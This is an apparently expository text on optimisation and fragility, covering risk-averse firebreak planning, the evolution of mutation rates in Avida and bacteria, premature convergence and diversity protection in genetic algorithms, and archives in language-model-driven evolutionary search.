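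The best plan therefore includes large fires, because the planner accepts them in places where they are expected to be rare. But the power law depends on where sparks are likely to fall. Marković and Gros note that it does not appear when sparks are equally likely everywhere or when they all fall within one small area. In the first case, the best patches are all the same size.

### A planner who fears large losses

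Newman and colleagues object to maximising average yield even when the forecast is perfect, since a plan with a high average can still include ruinous fires. They compare it to gambling strategies that maximise total return and end in certain ruin. Their alternative is to maximise the average of a *utility function*, which gives extra weight to large losses:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns, and α sets the planner's attitude to risk. At α = 1, every hectare counts equally, so the planner maximises yield. Lower values make the planner more risk-averse. When half the forest has already burned, losing a little more matters 16 times as much as losing the same amount from an intact forest at α = −3, and 64 times as much at α = −5. For any α below zero, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

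If the planner subtracts the cost of firebreaks from the average utility, the best patch size in two dimensions satisfies

p(r)s(r)^(3/2)[1 − s(r)]^(α−1) = ag

The table solves this equation for several patches, with the same spark risks and firebreak costs throughout. Sizes are shares of the whole forest.

| Patch size when maximising yield (α = 1) | Patch size at α = −3 | Patch size at α = −5 |
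|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.96% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 24% | 20% |
| 100% | 34% | 28% |

Risk aversion barely changes the small patches, where most sparks land, but it breaks up the largest ones, which helps to explain why it can reduce the yield so little. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, Newman and colleagues found a mean yield of 0.904 for the planner who only maximises yield, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. The most cautious plan gave up less than 2% of the yield, and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared.

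Newman and colleagues warn that the price "could certainly be larger" in other models, or in their own continuous model when firebreaks are expensive. Firebreaks take up unusually little space on the grid. Manning, Carlson and Doyle calculate in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that a firebreak across a grid of N by N cells uses N of the N² cells, or 1/N of the grid. This share is close to zero on a very large grid, so the planner could stop almost every fire, wherever the sparks fell, and give up almost none of the grid. Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, and it matters where the planner leaves them out only because they have a cost.

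### Protection against a wrong forecast

Newman and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the risk-averse plan would cope better with a wrong forecast or a gap in a firebreak. Its largest patches are smaller, so less forest would burn if a spark landed in an unexpected place or a fire crossed from one patch into another.

In the example with two halves, the conjecture is right but the benefit is small. A planner with α = −5 would reduce the eastern patches from 10% of the forest to 7.4%. If the forecast were reversed, the expected loss would be about 7.4% instead of 10%, still more than 20 times the loss with equal patches. The utility function makes the planner more averse to large fires, but the planner still relies on the map, and no eastern patch was large enough to threaten most of the forest. Protecting against an error in the map requires some firebreaks where the map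 shows little need for them.

In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) found that dividing the forest among several owners can produce such firebreaks. They split a grid of 128 by 128 cells into equal square plots and varied the number of owners from 1 to 16,384, which is one owner per cell. Each owner tried to maximise the expected number of trees surviving on their own plot, minus the cost of planting. Lightning was most likely in one corner. After the owners settled on their layouts, the researchers moved the centre of the lightning to random places and measured the loss.

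A single planner put most firebreaks near the dangerous corner, and the forest did badly when the lightning moved. When the forest was divided among 16 to 1,024 owners, it was much less fragile. Owners far from the corner could not rely on their neighbours to stop a fire, so they left firebreaks on their own land, sometimes jointly with the owner next door. A single planner would have regarded much of this empty land as waste. Yet with fewer than 256 owners, the forest's total value under the original lightning was usually close to what the single planner achieved.

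This protection had limits. Under the original lightning, the larger fires got bigger as the number of owners rose. When plots became very small, a firebreak took up too much of its owner's plot and mostly benefited other people. With 16,384 owners and free planting, every owner planted a tree and a single spark burned the whole forest. The firebreaks disappeared at that extreme for the same reason an operator drops a spare part when customers bear most of the losses from a failure.

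### Tests on real fires and blackouts

Large wildfires are far more common in reality than the patch-size formula predicts. The formula gives an exponent of −3/2, but Newman and colleagues cite a measured value of about −1/2. At the measured value, fires at least ten times as large are about 3 times rarer, compared with about 32 times rarer under the formula.

Manning and colleagues attribute the difference to the derivation's assumption that patch size changes smoothly from place to place. This is reasonable when firebreaks are plentiful and patches are small, but when firebreaks are scarce, patch size jumps sharply from one patch to the next. A second version of the theory divides a fixed budget of protection among separate categories of event, and under suitable assumptions about the data it predicts −1/2 for fires. They acknowledge that they have no clear real-world example of the first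 version, and suggest that records mostly cover large events, where protection is scarce.

In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), Moritz, Morais and colleagues compared the second version with fire records from several parts of the United States and from Australia. They also ran a detailed computer simulation of fires in the mountains of southern California. The records and the simulation both fitted the predicted curve closely. In Los Padres National Forest in California, the 15 largest of about 800 fires accounted for half the area burned over 85 years.

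Moritz and colleagues say that the fit does not prove the theory. Their simulation shows why, because it contains no planner or optimisation, only terrain, weather, vegetation and rules for how fire spreads. They suggest that the natural vegetation may already be organised to suit the local fires, but other explanations are possible. Petrovic, Alderson and Carlson (2012), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response*, obtained the same exponent from a model with no landscape. In that model, each burning parcel of land can ignite another or go out, and when the two are equally likely, fire sizes follow a power law with exponent −1/2.

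Other work makes the agreement less impressive. *Seeing through noise in power laws* (2023) examines 203,784 American wildfires and finds that only the largest 0.3% are consistent with a power law. This does not refute the version by Moritz and colleagues, who allowed the curve to bend at both ends, but a more flexible curve is easier to fit. *FRY, a global database of fire patch functional traits* reports that several analyses found that exponents differ significantly around the world, which counts against a single predicted value. *Re-inventing Willis* (2006) makes the more basic criticism that a generalised form of Carlson and Doyle's model produces the power law it is meant to explain only if three others are assumed.

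All these tests concern the sizes of fires, which several mechanisms can produce. Evidence that a system fails badly under hazards outside its objective would be more relevant. Moritz and colleagues came closer to this when they added a non-native grass that burns easily to their simulation. The grass spread after each fire until most fires covered nearly the whole landscape. But it would probably make fires worse in an unoptimised landscape too, so the result is weak evidence for the theory.

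*An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts* (2003) examines the choice of objective more directly, by comparing the theory with 15 years of power cuts in the western United States. The model closely matched blackout sizes in megawatts of lost power but not in the number of customers affected. The paper concludes that a system's protection cannot, in general, be assumed to be optimal for more than one measure of damage. A modified model that allows for misplaced protection fitted both sets of data reasonably well, though its extra freedom makes a good fit easier to achieve.

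## Digital organisms that evolved away their own mutation rate

The trusses and forests described earlier had designers or owners who chose what to optimise. Natural selection has no designer, but it still optimises, because organisms that leave more offspring become more common. One trait it acts on is the *mutation rate*, how often copying errors change an organism's genes when it reproduces.

Most mutations that have any effect do immediate harm. A few are helpful, but a population may wait many generations for one. The best long-term mutation rate is therefore high enough for a population to keep improving but low enough for it to keep its earlier gains. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether selection finds that rate, using Avida, software in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate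 and compete.

### How Avida works

*Digital Evolution* recounts that the physicist Christoph Adami began work on Avida in the early 1990s, after Tom Ray's earlier system had shown that computer programs can evolve. An Avida organism is a short program whose list of instructions serves as its genome. Some of the instructions copy the program, one instruction at a time, and a copying error replaces an instruction with a random one. The finished offspring replaces a randomly chosen organism, so programs that reproduce faster spread through the population.

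The digital organisms are programs that run faster, and therefore reproduce faster, if they can perform logical operations on numbers. One such operation compares two rows of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match. Clune and colleagues rewarded 77 operations, and each one that an organism could perform doubled its speed. The first organisms could copy themselves but could not perform any of the operations, so the ability to perform them had to arise through mutation.

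Each run began with 3,600 identical organisms, each made up of 100 instructions. They reproduced asexually, which gives high mutation rates a better chance of spreading. When a lineage with a high rate produces a helpful mutation, its descendants inherit both the mutation and the high rate, whereas sexual reproduction would soon separate them.

### The best rate and the rates that evolved

Clune and colleagues first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. The best rate was about 4.6. They then let the rate evolve. Offspring inherited their parent's rate, with a small random change about half the time. Half of these runs started above the best fixed rate and half below it.

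| Mutation rate | Final fitness compared with the first organisms (log₁₀) | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
| Evolving, started at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving, started at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

Both sets of evolving populations ended with mutation rates far below the best rate of 4.6. Those that started at 10 fell past it, while those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed more than a hundred times below it.

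The populations whose mutation rate evolved were also less fit at nearly every earlier stage, so Clune and colleagues reject the explanation that a low final rate was right for a late stage of evolution, when few improvements remain. They repeated the experiment with a different ancestor, more and fewer rewarded operations, periodic changes in the rewards, and several ways for the rate to change, including one that made increases more likely than decreases. They report that the rate ended too low every time, though they do not show the data.

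### Forty generations against two hundred and thirty

The fixed-rate runs suggest why this happened. Before generation 50, the populations with the lowest mutation rate were the fittest. Populations with a rate of 2.2 were then the fittest until about generation 230, after which those with a rate of 4.6 stayed ahead.

Each of those populations evolved alone in its world, so a high mutation rate had time to bring benefits. Clune and colleagues then put two kinds of organism in the same world, identical except that one mutated at the best long-run rate and the other never mutated. The organisms that never mutated drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with rates of 1 and 2.2 also beat those with the best long-run rate in all 50 runs, in fewer than 800 generations.

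A high mutation rate can immediately harm most offspring. At 4.6 mutations per genome, each of the 100 instructions has a 4.6% chance of changing, so fewer than 1% of offspring are exact copies of their parent. Many changes make no difference, but if a quarter of them are harmful, only 31% of offspring have no harmful mutations, compared with 58% at a rate of 2.2, 78% at a rate of 1 and all of them at a rate of zero.

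The organisms that never mutated could not improve, so evolution stopped once they had replaced the ones that mutated. The benefit of mutation would have counted towards fitness if it had appeared before then, but it did not.

### Evolution with and without valleys

Clune and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on the *fitness landscape*, an imaginary map where each point is a possible genome and its height is that genome's fitness. On a smooth landscape, a population can climb through a series of small improvements. A rugged landscape has peaks separated by valleys, so a population on a low peak can reach a higher one only through genomes that are less fit than its current one.

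The standard version of Avida has a rugged fitness landscape that is hard to adjust, so the researchers built a simpler version. Each genome had ten positions, each holding an A or a B, and fitness depended only on the number of Bs. Bs helped in one season and did harm in the next, and each season lasted 300 generations. To create a fitness valley, the researchers gave genomes with intermediate numbers of Bs the lowest possible fitness.

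With no valley or a narrow one, the mutation rate evolved close to the best fixed rate, whether it started at 1 or at 0.00001. These populations were slightly fitter than those with the best fixed rate because they could adjust their rate over time. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose because crossing needed more mutations, but the evolved rate fell until it was orders of magnitude too low. The seasons and the rules for changing the rate were the same in every case, so the difference came from the valley.

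### Winning most contests and losing the series

A wide valley makes a population wait longer for a helpful mutation, and until one appears, a high mutation rate only does harm. To test this, Clune and colleagues ran contests on a landscape with a wide valley, where the best rate was 0.24 mutations per genome. Organisms with that rate competed against an equal number with a lower rate for 300 generations, or one season. In half of the contests, all the organisms started on the low peak. In the other half, one organism with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, so its lineage did not have to wait.

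| Lower rate | With a wait: best rate won | With a wait: lower rate won | With a wait: undecided | No wait: best rate won | No wait: lower rate won | No wait: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | 2 | 10 | 249 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 149 | 24 | 77 | 242 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.12 | 185 | 12 | 53 | 229 | 1 | 20 |

Each row covers 250 contests with a wait and 250 without. The lower rates won 38 of the 750 contests with a wait and one of the 750 without.

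Even with a wait, the best rate won most of the contests. It still disappeared when the rate could evolve over many seasons, because every change of season starts another wait and gives lower rates another chance to win. Against a rate of 0.06, the best rate was eliminated in 24 of 250 contests, or 9.6%. If a population faced the same risk in each of 50 seasons, the best rate would have only about a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. This estimate is rough because a new rate in the evolving populations starts with a single organism, not half the population.

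Each fall in the mutation rate also makes a further fall more likely. Suppose that crossing the fitness valley takes four particular mutations in the same offspring. When mutations are rare, the chance of this is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the mutation rate, so halving the rate makes the average wait about 16 times as long. An even lower rate then has more time to take over, which lengthens the wait further. Clune and colleagues also varied the frequency of changes to the mutation rate over a 10,000-fold range. This affected how fast the rate fell but not the level at which it settled.

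### Worlds that reward mutation

Mutation rates do not always collapse. Dees and Bahar (2010), in *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model*, point out that a benefit to later generations cannot by itself make a high rate spread now. But a gene that raises the mutation rate can spread along with a helpful mutation it has just produced. *The fixation probability of rare mutators in finite asexual populations* (2008) describes a model by Leigh in which this happens after each change in the environment. High rates become more common just after the change, because the few organisms suited to the new conditions come mostly from lineages that mutate often. They then become less common until the environment changes again.

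Nilsson and Snoad, in *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments*, calculate which rate should win when a single fitness peak keeps moving. It is approximately

k/(στ)

mutations per genome, where k is the number of mutations between the old peak and the new one, σ is the fitness of the best genome relative to the rest, and τ is the number of generations between moves. If the peak moves by one mutation every 100 generations and the best genome is twice as fit as the others, the formula gives 0.005. If the peak never moves, it gives zero. In their simulations, evolving rates stayed near the predicted value. The peak moved by only one mutation at a time, however, so the population never had a wide valley to cross.

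Later work with Avida also found that a changing environment can keep the mutation rate from falling. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used two environments, each of which rewarded operations that the other penalised. In populations that started with 0.1 mutations per genome, the median rate fell to about 0.0007 in a constant environment but stayed at about 0.09 when the environments switched every 30 generations or so. The rate also fell sharply when the environments switched too fast, every three generations.

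The populations that kept a high mutation rate adapted better to new conditions. When the researchers offered 127 new operations, populations from the 30-generation environment evolved the ability to perform a median of 42, compared with 30 for the original organism and 18 for populations from the fastest-changing environment. Giving the evolved rates to other organisms reproduced these differences, so the mutation rate caused them.

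This result is compatible with the earlier study, although Kumawat and colleagues present it as a contrast. The seasons in the earlier experiment also changed, and the mutation rate still collapsed where the fitness valleys were wide. In the newer experiment, populations in the 30-generation environment evolved genomes only one or two mutations away from a form suited to the other environment, so the wait for a helpful mutation was short. When the researchers fixed the mutation rate and tested every mutant one or two mutations away, a typical genome had about 46,000 that suited the other environment, compared with one for a typical genome evolved in a constant environment.

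The newer experiment also shows that the mutation rate stayed higher, but not that this rate was the best. The researchers compared it with the rate that produced the most mutants suited to the other environment, not with the rate that gave the highest final fitness. The populations did not all settle on one best value either, since those that began with 0.01 mutations per genome ended at about 0.02 in the same switching environment.

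Bacteria show the same rise and fall. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* (2017), Swings, Van den Bergh and colleagues grew 20 lines of *E. coli* in increasing concentrations of alcohol for about two years. Eight lines evolved to tolerate 7% or more, and all eight had higher mutation rates than the original strain. The other twelve had lower rates and tolerated at most 6%. When the researchers kept one of the fast-mutating populations at a constant 7%, its mutation rate fell almost to the original level within about 150 generations, and fewer of its cells died. Selection had removed the extra variation once the bacteria no longer needed it in their current conditions.

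A high mutation rate can also persist because it does little harm. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice and found that strains with mutation rates up to 1,000 times normal coexisted with others for more than 1,000 generations. The pattern of mutations suggested that a typical harmful one reduced fitness by no more than about 0.01% per generation, so selection against the high rate would have been weak.

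### Selecting whole lineages

Under ordinary selection, a lineage that cannot adapt may still win because it reproduces faster in the short term. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) instead made survival depend on the ability to adapt. They kept four populations, each with eight separate lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Each lineage had to mutate back and forth between a type that forms a mat on the surface of its liquid and a type that does not. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful lineage.

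In two of the populations, lineages with mutation rates 300 and 350 times the normal level took over. In a third, a short sequence in one gene began to repeat, which at its peak made the gene mutate about 10,000 times as often as before. Each change in the number of repeats could switch the gene on or off and so turn one type into the other. The overall mutation rate didn't rise, so the lineage could make the one change it needed without damaging the rest of its genome. After these mutations appeared, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. The fourth population died out at the 48th switch.

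The protection came from the researchers' rule, which put lineages through the same kind of test repeatedly. If the researchers had not replaced failed lineages with copies of successful ones, all four populations would have gone extinct early.

### Setting the rate from outside

The simplest remedy is to fix the mutation rate. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often do better than an evolving one on complex problems. Fixing the rate works like the fail-safe constraint on a truss. Selection can still remove harmful mutants, but it cannot prevent them by stopping mutation.

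Fixing the mutation rate means that someone has to choose it. Clune and colleagues found the best rate by running 50 full experiments at each of 15 values, and a good rate for one problem may be useless for another. In *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, Campos, Adami and Wilke simulated genomes of 32 genes on an artificial rugged landscape. Average fitness was highest at about 0.03 mutations per genome, and selection had stopped having any effect by about 3. Selection would therefore have had no effect there at 4.6, the best rate in Avida.

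The best mutation rate also depends on what the experimenter wants. In the same simulations, the fittest single individuals appeared at a rate of about 0.16, five times the rate that was best for average fitness. An engineer who needs one good design would choose the higher rate and accept a lower average. Campos and colleagues suggest using short trial runs to find the rate at which the population starts to drift off its fitness peaks, then setting the rate slightly lower.

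Even a well-chosen mutation rate may suit only part of the search. Stich, Manrubia and Lázaro (2010), in *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations*, simulated populations of RNA molecules and suddenly changed the shape that selection favoured. Well-adapted populations with little variety adjusted faster if their mutation rate went up, while less adapted but more varied ones did better if it went down. Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, built a problem that needs a high rate in one region and a low rate in another. They proved that a population with an evolving rate can solve it efficiently, while one with a fixed rate or a random mixture of rates fails.

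*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the mutation rate adjustable, but assigns each of several rates to a group of candidate solutions and scores it by the best improvement in that group. A rate that evolves in the usual way depends, in effect, on the average result of its mutations. On rugged problems the average mutation does harm, so a rate of zero gives the best average.

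When the score is the best result in a group, some mutation always scores better than none. Small mutations are about as likely to improve a solution as to worsen it, and the size of the change is proportional to the mutation rate. The average change is therefore close to zero whatever the rate. But the best change in a group of ten is typically an improvement of about 1.5 standard deviations, and the standard deviation grows with the rate.

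In tests on standard mathematical problems, the method usually found better solutions than fixed or ordinarily evolving rates, without evaluating more candidate solutions. Its rates were also close to those found by a procedure that took much more computation, because it repeatedly tested many rates over the next 100 generations and picked the best. When Kumar and colleagues scored the rates by the average of each group instead, the results were worse.

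The method still depends on some improvement appearing within one generation. It did poorly on MountainCar, where a program must learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Kumar and colleagues suggest that rewards there were too rare to distinguish one mutation rate from another.

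## Evolutionary search that converges too early

A population's variety comes from both new mutations and existing differences among its members. Selection can lower an evolving mutation rate over many generations, as it did among the digital organisms, but it removes existing differences much faster. This is easiest to see in *genetic algorithms*, programs that search for good designs by imitating natural selection.

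A genetic algorithm for designing an antenna might start with 1,000 random shapes, each written as a string of numbers. It scores every shape in a simulator and chooses parents. In *tournament selection*, it draws a few shapes at random, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until it has 1,000 parents, many of them copies of the same shape. *Crossover* then joins part of one parent's string to part of another's, and mutation changes a few numbers at random. The new shapes replace the old ones, and the algorithm repeats the process for the next generation.

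### How fast one candidate takes over

In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb calculate the effect of selection without crossover or mutation. Suppose each tournament has s entrants, and a share Q of the population scores below the best candidate. One of these weaker candidates can win a tournament only if all s entrants are weaker, which has probability Q^s. The weaker share therefore falls from Q to Q^s in one generation, and to Q^(s^t) after t generations.

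If the best candidate starts with one copy, Q is 1 − 1/N at first. The *takeover time* is the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place in the population. It is approximately

(ln N + ln ln N)/ln s

For 1,000 candidates and tournaments of two, this gives 12.8 generations.

| Generation | Share of the population that is a copy of the best candidate |
|---|---|
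| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 12 | 98.3% |
| 13 | 99.97% |

Increasing the population from a thousand to a million less than doubles the time that copies of the best shape take to fill it, to about 24 generations. Larger tournaments speed this up, and with ten entrants the copies fill a population of 1,000 in about four generations. The size of the lead makes no difference, because a tournament depends only on which score is higher, so a shape that is 0.1% better than the rest spreads as fast as one that is twice as good.

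These figures are averages. In the first generation, the single best candidate has about a 14% chance of entering no tournament and disappearing. Chance also removes variety among candidates with equal scores, an effect called *genetic drift*. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes a separate "noise takeover time" to measure it.

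A working genetic algorithm also has crossover and mutation, so it does not end with 1,000 identical candidates. But crossing two nearly identical parents produces a candidate almost the same as both. Goldberg and Deb therefore treat the takeover time as a rough guide to when mutation becomes the main source of new designs.

*Premature convergence* happens when the population becomes nearly uniform before it has found a good solution. Suppose the leading antenna has the right values for 15 of its 20 numbers. As its copies replace the weaker shapes, its five wrong values spread, and the right values for those five numbers that some weaker shapes carried disappear. Only mutation can then bring them back. If mutation corrects any given number in one offspring in 1,000, a population of 1,000 will correct that number in about one generation. If two numbers must change together to raise the score,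 the average wait is about 1,000 generations, and for three numbers it is about a million.

Selection removes the variety because it scores each candidate separately. If a mediocre shape has one useful number, its score doesn't reflect what a later crossover could do with that number. Any benefit would appear in the scores of the shape's offspring, too late to help it survive the current generation.

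Reducing optimisation pressure slows the loss of diversity, but with too little pressure the search may not find a good solution in a reasonable time, according to SAS's software manual *Genetic Algorithms*. Goldberg and Deb also examined Genitor, an algorithm that always discards the worst candidate. In its strongest form, the number of copies of the best candidate initially grows about 7.4-fold per generation, compared with twofold under tournaments of two. They suspect that Genitor's designer turned to large populations and to several separate ones because of the resulting premature convergence.

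### Searching for novelty in a maze

Variety matters most when following the score leads away from the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem *deceptive* if following the score is unlikely to lead a reasonable evolutionary algorithm to the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers further in, which seems to take them further from escape.

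The experiment evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through each of two mazes. The robot could sense its distance to walls and the direction of the goal. The first version of the search scored each robot by how close it was to the goal in a straight line when its time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one could score better than a robot on the correct route.

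The second version ignored the goal and rewarded *novelty*. It compared a robot's final position with those of other robots in the population and with an archive of earlier positions that had been new when a robot first reached them. The novelty score was the average distance to the nearest of these positions:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]/k

Here x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. The first robot to reach a dead end scores highly, but the score falls as more robots finish there. Both versions used the same algorithm and settings, and a third version selected robots at random. Each run on the two enclosed mazes tested up to 250,000 robots.

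| Maze | Runs solved when rewarding novelty | Runs solved when rewarding closeness to the goal | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, searching for novelty took 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when searching for the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, and the controllers evolved by searching for novelty walked significantly further.

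The straight-line distance was a poor proxy for progress through a maze. The distance along the correct route would have been much better, but measuring it would have required solving the maze first. Novelty search only required choosing what counts as different behaviour.

That choice is also a proxy, because it stands in for the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. When two walls were removed, a robot could earn novelty by leaving the maze and wandering outside, without learning anything about the route. The success rate fell from 98% to 5%, and the ordinary score did no better. The result shows that rewarding variety works poorly when there are endless useless ways to be different.

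Some kinds of variety matter more than others. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots equally far from the goal but on opposite sides of it counted as the same, even if only one was on a useful route. A coarse four-by-four grid of positions was much less harmful, making the search about three times slower but still keeping distant places separate.

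Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a good description should treat candidates as the same only when their descendants have similar chances of success. Nobody can calculate those chances for a realistic problem, so a designer has to guess which differences matter. The paper also describes Lehman and Stanley's later remedy for large open spaces, which is to give a novelty score of zero to any candidate that falls below a minimum standard of performance. In the open maze, for example, such a rule could disqualify any robot that left the maze.

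### Rewarding small programs

In *genetic programming*, each candidate is a computer program, usually arranged as a tree with operations such as AND and OR where the branches meet and inputs at the ends. Crossover swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another. The programs tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call *bloat*.

A bloated program may contain unused code that has no effect on its output but can still protect its offspring. If a program has only ten elements, all of them useful, and crossover replaces a branch at a random element, every replacement disrupts working code. If 90 unused elements are added, nine replacements in ten leave the working code alone. Langdon found in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that crossover stopped being disruptive in programs with about a million elements.

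A penalty on length reflects the time unused code takes to run, but not its possible benefit to the next generation. Yet unused code also slows evolution by preventing useful changes along with harmful ones. Langdon's populations had effectively converged even though nearly every program in them was different.

In *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, de Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001) rewarded programs for being small and diverse as well as correct. The programs had to solve *even parity*, which means deciding whether an even number of inputs are switched on. The method solved the three-, four- and five-input versions efficiently compared with earlier work, and found what the researchers believed were the smallest possible programs. The populations stayed diverse despite being extremely small.

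*The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming* (Badran and Rockett, 2010) reviews a 2003 follow-up by de Jong and Pollack that included runs without the reward for diversity. When the search rewarded only correctness and small size, and crossover was the only source of new programs, the population quickly collapsed to programs with a single element. The population did not collapse in runs that also had mutation and protected diversity.

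A single-element program for parity repeats one of its inputs, so it is right half the time. Finding a more accurate program is hard, but crossover can easily produce a smaller one. The search kept a program unless another was at least as good on both accuracy and size and better on one of them. Larger programs can never eliminate a single-element program under this rule, because they are worse on size. Crossing two single-element programs only produces more of them, so once they become common, the search stops making progress.

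De Jong and Pollack concluded that rewarding small size requires protecting diversity. Badran and Rockett dispute this because the earlier runs had added mutation and diversity protection together. They repeated the experiment on six-input parity with a population of 100. With crossover alone, the population collapsed every time, within about ten generations under one type of crossover. Adding mutation without diversity protection prevented the collapse in every repetition, and experiments on four sets of real data gave the same result.

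Their mutation was unusually strong because it altered every new program. When they applied it to only a quarter, half or three quarters of new programs, part of the population still collapsed. Most of the protection came from mutations at the root of the tree, which replace the whole program. These turned single-element programs back into larger ones before the single-element programs could accumulate. Both studies support the conclusion that the search needs a way to restore variety, but they differ on whether it needs an explicit reward for diversity.

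Badran and Rockett also tried setting a minimum tree depth without mutation. The population collapsed to trees of exactly that depth, so a minimum of five levels produced only trees five levels deep. The constraint preserved size, as a fail-safe constraint preserves spare bars, but not the differences between programs.

Mutation can also slow the search if it inserts large branches, because larger programs take longer to evaluate. In one set of experiments, runs averaged 9.5 seconds with branches two levels deep and 816 seconds with branches ten levels deep. The larger branches brought no statistically significant improvement on new data.

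The search in these experiments stopped because it lost its variety of working programs. Removing the unused code does not seem to have been the main problem, since De Jong and Pollack found that controlling size gave better programs for the same amount of computing on all three of their test problems.

### What protecting variety costs

*Fitness sharing*, which Goldberg and Richardson introduced in 1987, lowers a candidate's score when the population contains many similar candidates. In its simplest form, the algorithm divides the score by the number of similar candidates, including the candidate itself. Suppose one type of antenna scores 10 and another scores 6. A population of 80 is in balance with 50 of the first type and 30 of the second, because every candidate then has a shared score of 0.2. Without fitness sharing, selection would soon remove the second type.

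Fitness sharing needs no extra evaluations in each generation, since it adjusts scores the algorithm already has. But in this example, 37.5% of the evaluations now go to the weaker type. The computer must also compare every pair of candidates, almost 500,000 comparisons for a population of 1,000. Lehman and Stanley point out that fitness sharing can still fail if dead ends are common or if differences between the strings are only weakly related to differences in behaviour.

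*Islands* are groups within the population that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best candidates. Suppose ten islands of 100 candidates form a ring, and each sends candidates to its two neighbours every 20 generations. By Goldberg and Deb's formula, copies of the best candidate fill its own island in about nine generations. But they need five exchanges to reach the farthest island, so they take more than 100 generations to fill the whole population, compared with 13 without islands.

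Half of the first 100,000 evaluations then go to islands that the leading candidate has not yet reached. Much of that work is wasted if the leader was already on the way to the best solution, but the other islands may find something better if it was heading for a dead end.

*MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best candidate of each kind in a grid. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to retrieve documents, uses such a grid, with one axis for a program's length and another for how much its text differs from the other programs. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the new program scores higher than the one already there. A long program therefore cannot replace a short one, however well it scores.

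If a search chooses parents equally from every cell of a ten-by-ten grid, only 1% of evaluations would build directly on the best program. Designers can choose the best programs more often, at some risk of premature convergence. They also have to choose the grid's axes, and the grid protects only the differences that those axes measure. Measuring variety by program text can mislead, because nearly all the programs in Langdon's populations differed in their text even though the populations had effectively converged.

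Protecting variety devotes more of each generation's work to candidates that score poorly now, but it can reduce the total number of evaluations because the search may avoid thousands of them around a dead end. Searching for novelty solved the medium maze with a third as many evaluations as searching for the goal.

### Archives for language models

Since 2025, many evolutionary systems have used language models to make the changes. The model reads an existing program and writes a new version, an automatic test scores it, and the system stores good results for later use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) works this way on mathematical and engineering problems. Its database uses islands or MAP-Elites to balance score against variety in features such as program length, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

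Wasted evaluations matter more in these systems because each one can be slow. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that a later version of AlphaEvolve allowed up to 1,000 seconds per evaluation. At that limit, 1,000 evaluations would take a single machine more than 11 days. *TurboEvolve* (2026) therefore adjusts the number of candidates per model request during the search, and warns that starting with redundant programs wastes compute.

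In *CUCo* (2026), the archive also supplies the model with high-scoring programs alongside the parent it is changing, so the model can use ideas from outside the parent's line of descent. *CUCo* uses islands specifically to prevent premature convergence.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) records every attempt, including failures, and gives each island its own grid. After a set number of attempts, it shows an island's language model some of the best programs from the two neighbouring islands. The model can use or ignore them, so a successful program does not automatically displace the local ones.

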